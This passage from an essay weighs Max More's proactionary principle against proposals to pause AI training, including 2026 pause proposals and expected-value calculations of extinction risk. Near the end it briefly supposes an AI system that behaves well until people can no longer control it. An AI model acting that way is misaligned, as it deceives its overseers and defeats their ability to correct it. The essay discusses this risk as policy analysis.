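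Andreessen does not name More, though, and he reaches his conclusion by a different route. He calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, arguing that a machine isn't alive and so has no goals. On that view there is no danger to weigh against the benefits, whereas More accepts that the danger exists and asks people to make that comparison. Andreessen's argument also doesn't rule out great harm, since an AI system could cause it while carrying out a task that its developers specified badly, whether or not it was alive.

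Four months later, Andreessen went further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI will cost lives and that preventable deaths caused by holding it back are "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes the passage where he lists the precautionary principle, "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the names of a campaign against technology.

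In *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, the writer James Pethokoukis asked Andreessen to defend the line about murder. Andreessen appealed to opportunity cost, an idea he credited to Frédéric Bastiat, a nineteenth-century French economist who contrasted the visible effects of a policy with the unseen ones. The unseen effects of restricting AI include the deaths of patients who needed a cure that AI might have found. This is More's point about lost opportunities, but Andreessen applies it only to restrictions. A full count would also include deaths caused by releasing an AI system too early.

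Journalists and scholars have made similar arguments more calmly. The libertarian magazine Reason, citing Thierer, opposed more than 500 state AI bills on the grounds that rules against experimentation leave existing dangers in place. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock say that precaution could push AI development into countries with less oversight and delay its benefits, and that a principle based on uncertainty gives regulators little idea of what to regulate. But they acknowledge the appeal of precaution, because some harms from AI may be hard or impossible to reverse.

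### Effective accelerationism and the extropians

The founders of e/acc have a closer cultural connection with More. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "BasedBeffJezos", called his company Extropic, and More's newsletter is called *Extropic Thoughts*. More's circle used the word "extropy" in the 1990s for its optimistic philosophy of human improvement. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, a transhumanist who discovered extropy in that decade welcomes e/acc as a relative of the older movement.

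Shared vocabulary is weak evidence that the accelerationists took their policy from More. Verdon and his colleagues appealed to thermodynamics and evolution. They held, for example, that nobody need worry about highly intelligent AI without consciousness, because conscious forms of intelligence would outcompete it. This is a prediction about where natural processes lead, whereas More's rule is a method for choosing between courses of action. People would not need such a rule if natural processes reliably led to good outcomes.

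### The proposals of 2026

Calls to slow AI became more frequent in 2026, and some came from inside the industry. In June, several outlets reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had called for a pause in development of the most capable AI systems. *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a LessWrong forum post, disputed that description. According to Fudan University, Anthropic was concerned that AI systems would begin to develop their own successors, so that progress would no longer depend on the pace of human research and governments would struggle to keep up.

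In July the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of cyberattacks and bioterrorism and asked developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities, using the slogan "Pace the Frontier". Blanchette and Vaast, in *Cyber attacks?* (2026), wanted developers to use the extra time to anticipate failures, which is close to the third option that Wood had put to More.

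Opponents answered with several arguments More had used. Improve the News Foundation's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause frontier development* (2026) summarises the critics' view that the case for a pause depends on "stacked premises". This is much like the eight conditions in More's 2023 essay. The critics also thought a pause would increase the danger, because people need practical experience with AI to build defences against its misuse. That is a good reason to keep studying existing systems, but it doesn't show that developers must keep training more powerful ones.

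Others questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of pursuing a "regulatory capture agenda" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He believed it was using fear to win rules that would shut out cheaper open-source competitors. More had warned of regulatory capture in 2023, and Andreessen had too, but the idea comes from an older tradition in economics, and More credited the economist Gordon Tullock.

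Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most far-reaching proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress has not passed it. Reason (November 2026) objected to its breadth in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. The proposed department is the kind of central agency More had opposed three years earlier.

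No prominent opponent of the 2026 proposals appears to have used the word "proactionary". Opponents could object to weak evidence, lost benefits or self-interested regulation without it, and American readers were more likely to recognise "innovation" as the alternative to precaution.

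## Does the principle, applied as written, count against an AI pause?

More asks people to count the losses a restriction would cause as fully as the harms it would prevent, so the natural way to test his principle is to apply it to a specific proposal. Suppose that for one year, governments halt the training of AI models more capable than any that exist now.

### Counting lives

Let p be the probability of human extinction from AI without the halt, and q the probability with it. Let N be the number of people alive, and D the number who die because the benefits of AI arrive a year late. On average the halt saves (p − q)N lives and costs D. If only people alive today count, it has the higher expected value when

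(p − q)N > D

and it breaks even when p − q equals D/N. N is about 8 billion. If D is 1 million, the halt must cut the risk of extinction by 0.0125 percentage points, or one chance in 8,000. If D is 40 million, it must cut the risk by 0.5 points, or one chance in 200. Both values of D are illustrative, because nobody knows how many lives a year's delay would cost.

The break-even cut has an upper limit of 0.78 points, though, which it would reach only if AI would have prevented every death. That limit uses the estimate in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) of 170,000 deaths a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year. The 40 million figure already assumes AI that can prevent almost two-thirds of all deaths, and AI that powerful would probably also be more dangerous than today's. For example, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) notes in *Which Future?* that researchers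 who design viruses for gene therapy need to know how a virus evades the immune system, and that the same knowledge would help someone design a pandemic. Anyone who combines a high D with a very low p therefore has to explain why the benefits would come without the dangers.

Bostrom's own results are much less friendly to a pause. He also counts only existing people. If superintelligence stopped them ageing, he estimates that they would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40, so launching it at once would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. But that compares launching now with never launching, and a one-year halt is neither. For delays he derives a best waiting time:

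t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Here p₀ is the risk at the start, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is about nine years.

Bostrom sets the annual death rate, m₀, at 1/40, or 2.5%, because people have about 40 years left on average. Only about 0.78% of people actually die each year, so his formula overstates the loss from a short delay roughly threefold. At the actual death rate, a one-year halt that cut the risk from 20% to 18% would save 160 million expected lives and lose at most 62 million.

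His better argument is about when to pause. He expects safety researchers to make their fastest progress in the weeks and months after an AGI-capable system exists, because they can then test that system and use it in their research. He would therefore move quickly to that point and pause briefly before full deployment. If he is right, a pause now would reduce the risk less than a pause of the same length later.

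### When a pause backfires, and who counts

The result reverses if a halt gives the lead to less careful developers. Suppose the leading laboratories run a 5% risk of causing extinction and could reduce it to 4% by spending the year on safety. Suppose also that a rival whose systems carry a 10% risk has a 30% chance of taking the lead in the meantime. Then q is 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 10%, or 5.8%, and the halt adds 64 million expected deaths to those from the delay. With D at 40 million, even an 8.3% chance that the rival takes the lead would cancel the benefit.

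Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Developers might work in secret or move to less cooperative countries, and an exemption for national security might push AI into the military. Hardware could also keep improving during the halt, so progress would jump when training resumed. An international agreement with inspections would help with some of these problems, but Bostrom fears it might harden into a permanent ban or a global system of control.

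Counting future generations lowers the threshold for a halt. If there would be 100 future people for every person alive today, extinction would take 101 times as many lives, and the 0.5-point threshold would fall to about 0.005 points. In 2013 Bostrom went much further, estimating that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million lives, more than the number of people who die in a year.

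But delay can also endanger future generations. Suppose that nuclear war or an engineered pandemic has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity in any given year, and that superintelligence would remove this danger. A one-year halt must then cut the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points to reduce the overall risk of extinction. The number of future people doesn't change this threshold, because a larger future population also increases the loss if a halt backfires. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs these two kinds of danger against each other, and Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent from AI could be a rational gamble.

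In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom apparently replied that he would not defend counting only existing people as the correct stance. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), still holds him responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first. Haggstrom also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

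More's principle partly supports Haggstrom, because it says decision-makers should let people make their own trade-offs wherever feasible. That is hardly feasible when the risk is extinction, since a developer takes the risk on everyone's behalf. Bostrom shows that old and sick people have more reason to want an early launch than young and healthy people do, so any launch date imposes one group's trade-off on another.

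### The rules that come before the sum

A regulator who followed More's list might never do this arithmetic. The burden of proof falls on whoever wants the halt, and More does not say how strong their evidence must be. If they need only show that (p − q)N probably exceeds D, expert forecasts might be enough. If they must prove that AI would cause extinction, they can't, because only extinction itself would prove it. Vanuatu's ambassador, Robert van Lierop, said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when small island states faced a similar demand over climate change in 1991 (quoted in Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

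More would also consider a restriction only if the harm is significantly probable, and he gives no figure for that either. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 2%. A halt that cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.4% would save 48 million expected lives, more than the 40 million it would lose under the higher illustrative estimate. The regulator would still reject the halt without comparing these numbers, because the 1% risk is below the threshold.

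More also gives priority to proven and immediate threats over hypothetical and distant ones. Cancer and heart disease are killing people now, while extinction by AI is a prediction. This seems to count against a halt only if new AI would cure those diseases, which is also a prediction. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, contrasts the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of agreement about existential risk. Some benefits are certain because people already have them, but a halt to new training would leave those in place.

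What this priority applies to also depends on the version. In the drafts of 2004 and July 2005, More made the preference for proven threats a separate rule, which could apply to deciding whether to restrict a technology at all. In November 2005, he moved it into a list of priorities for choosing among remedies for side effects. Under that wording, it might help officials choose between a halt and compulsory safety tests, but it doesn't support doing nothing.

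Other rules on the list favour a halt. More gives priority to irreversible effects, and extinction is irreversible. He gives a harm less weight the more people could adapt to it, so extinction keeps its full weight. He wants restrictions to be proportionate, and a one-year halt is modest compared with the danger of extinction. He also wants officials to revisit their decisions, and a halt with an end date requires them to.

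More does not say which of these rules prevails. He puts two of the conflicting ones in the same clause, which gives priority both to more certain threats and to irreversible ones. In a 2007 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan picked out this passage as among the best of the principle. A reader replied that it could be "dangerously misleading" without the words "ceteris paribus" (other things being equal).

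The reader's suggestion would remove much of the conflict. Each priority would only break ties between otherwise equal measures, and the choice would usually depend on their expected values. This fits More's opening statement, where he asks for measures proportionate to the probability and size of their effects. But it does not help with the threshold of significant probability, because More made that a condition for considering a restriction at all.

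The opening statement is also ambiguous. It favours measures with the highest payoff "relative to their costs", which could mean the ratio of payoff to costs or the difference between them. Suppose that compulsory safety tests would save 8 million expected lives and lose 100,000, while a halt would save 80 million and lose 40 million. The tests save 80 lives for each one lost and the halt saves only two, but the halt has the larger net gain, 40 million lives against 7.9 million. Elsewhere More asks for the highest expected value, which would favour the halt.

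Supporters and opponents of a pause can therefore both accurately quote More in support of their positions. Holbrook and Briggle argue that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less in policy making than they first appear to, and that neither should determine what people do. In any case, More's principle could not determine whether to pause AI until someone had ranked its rules by priority.

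### Learning, track records and liability

More wants people to learn by acting, but as Wood told him, that works only if they survive their mistakes. Nielsen illustrates this with two examples from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll. They expected a yield of 6 megatons but got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the lithium isotopes in the bomb would stay inert. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, but scientists could correct the mistake afterwards. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion could ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere, and had concluded that it could not. If a bomb had proved them wrong, nobody would have been left to correct the mistake.

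More answers that halting a technology also stops people learning, because they can no longer try different experiments. He thinks people are already bad at making rational decisions and that prohibition would make them worse at it. This is a serious drawback, and aviation shows how much people can learn from accidents. After the Comet airliner crashes of the 1950s, de Havilland strengthened the aircraft's cabin, and over the last 50 years airline deaths per passenger have fallen by a factor of about 50. But aeroplanes crash one at a time, and passengers and airlines notice at once. Nielsen points out that companies deal with harm much less well when it is slow or falls on outsiders, as with asbestos and carbon dioxide.

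During a halt to training, researchers could keep experimenting with existing models but could not learn how more capable ones behave. Bostrom's argument about timing gives them a good reason to want to know, but the dispute is over whether they could find out safely.

More's appeal to past successes has a similar limit, because no one would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. Even a large risk can go a long time without causing a disaster. Nielsen notes that 81 years have passed since anyone used nuclear weapons in war, and that on at least two occasions a single person prevented a full-scale exchange. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would still have been 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%.

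The best reply is that people have predicted many disasters that never came. Caplan defends "blanket skepticism" about such predictions, and the history is a fair reason to start with a low estimate of p, but a low estimate may not defeat the case for a halt. If a sceptic puts the risk of extinction at 1%, a halt would have to remove only one-eightieth of that risk when D is 1 million, but half of it when D is 40 million.

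More prefers liability to prohibition, but liability cannot compensate anyone for extinction. His defenders can answer that liability influences developers before a catastrophe happens. A developer who pays heavily for small disasters has a reason to prevent large ones, and courts could award extra damages for near misses.

Druzin and colleagues make the related point that criminal law would be useless after extinction but would let a state prosecute the people responsible for lesser attacks by an AI system. This helps if small failures come before large ones and have the same causes, but not if a system behaves well until people can no longer control it.

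### Reversibility and catastrophe

The futurist Jamais Cascio, dissatisfied with both precaution and More's principle, proposed an alternative in 2006. *Cascio's Reversibility Principle* (2006), a blog post, quotes him as wanting "a strong bias towards the ability to step back" from a decision if harm becomes more likely. Like More, Cascio counts the benefits that people lose by not going ahead and wants them to reconsider as evidence arrives. But he gives reversibility clear priority, which More does not. His main example is genetically modified organisms, which he thinks engineers should design to be removable from the environment.

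A one-year halt does well on this test because governments can lift it, whereas people might be unable to withdraw a superintelligence. The halt is not fully reversible, since deaths during the delay can't be undone and a laboratory may never recover its lead. And if a halt is always easier to reverse than a launch, the same reasoning supports renewing it every year. Bostrom has a similar worry, that each new group of leaders would find its own reasons to wait.

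Cascio conceded that people may be unable to reverse a technology or predict its effects, and he offered his principle only as a heuristic. The blogger doubted that companies would withdraw profitable products or that armies would give up weapons. If that doubt is justified, the best time to stop is before deployment, which somewhat strengthens the case for an early halt.

Cass Sunstein has an objection to strong precaution similar to More's, but he accepts a narrower form of precaution. Druzin and colleagues report that his book *Laws of Fear* (2005) includes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for potentially catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. In such cases he would allow a large margin of safety and ask for less evidence that the harm is likely, but he would still have regulators choose the cheapest way of achieving their goal.

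This avoids More's threshold of significant probability, which is useless when nobody knows the probability. It would support some action on AI, but a halt only if less drastic measures, such as compulsory testing or better security, could not give the same protection. It also becomes hard to apply if the halt might lead to a catastrophe, such as a war over suspected cheating. Regulators would then need to compare the two dangers, which would again require estimating p and q as well as they could.

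### Does international law already require precaution?

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to act on the risk of extinction from AI, even without scientific agreement about its probability. They treat precaution as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life. Under human rights law, states must protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private companies. The danger need not be immediate. In a 2022 case against Australia, the United Nations Human Rights Committee considered threats to life from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years away.

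The argument is plausible, but it extends the law further than most authorities have. Many of the precedents concern the environment or public health, and Druzin and colleagues cite several sources against their own view. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of law. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute over pulp mills, that a precautionary approach did not reverse the burden of proof under the treaty at issue. Druzin and colleagues would like AI developers to bear that burden, since they have most of the information about their products, but admit that the idea has too little international support.

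Even if a court accepted the duty, it might not require a pause. States have some choice in how they protect life, and Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation to others. A government might meet the duty by licensing and supervising developers. If it did halt training, precaution could help it defend the decision against a challenge under trade law.
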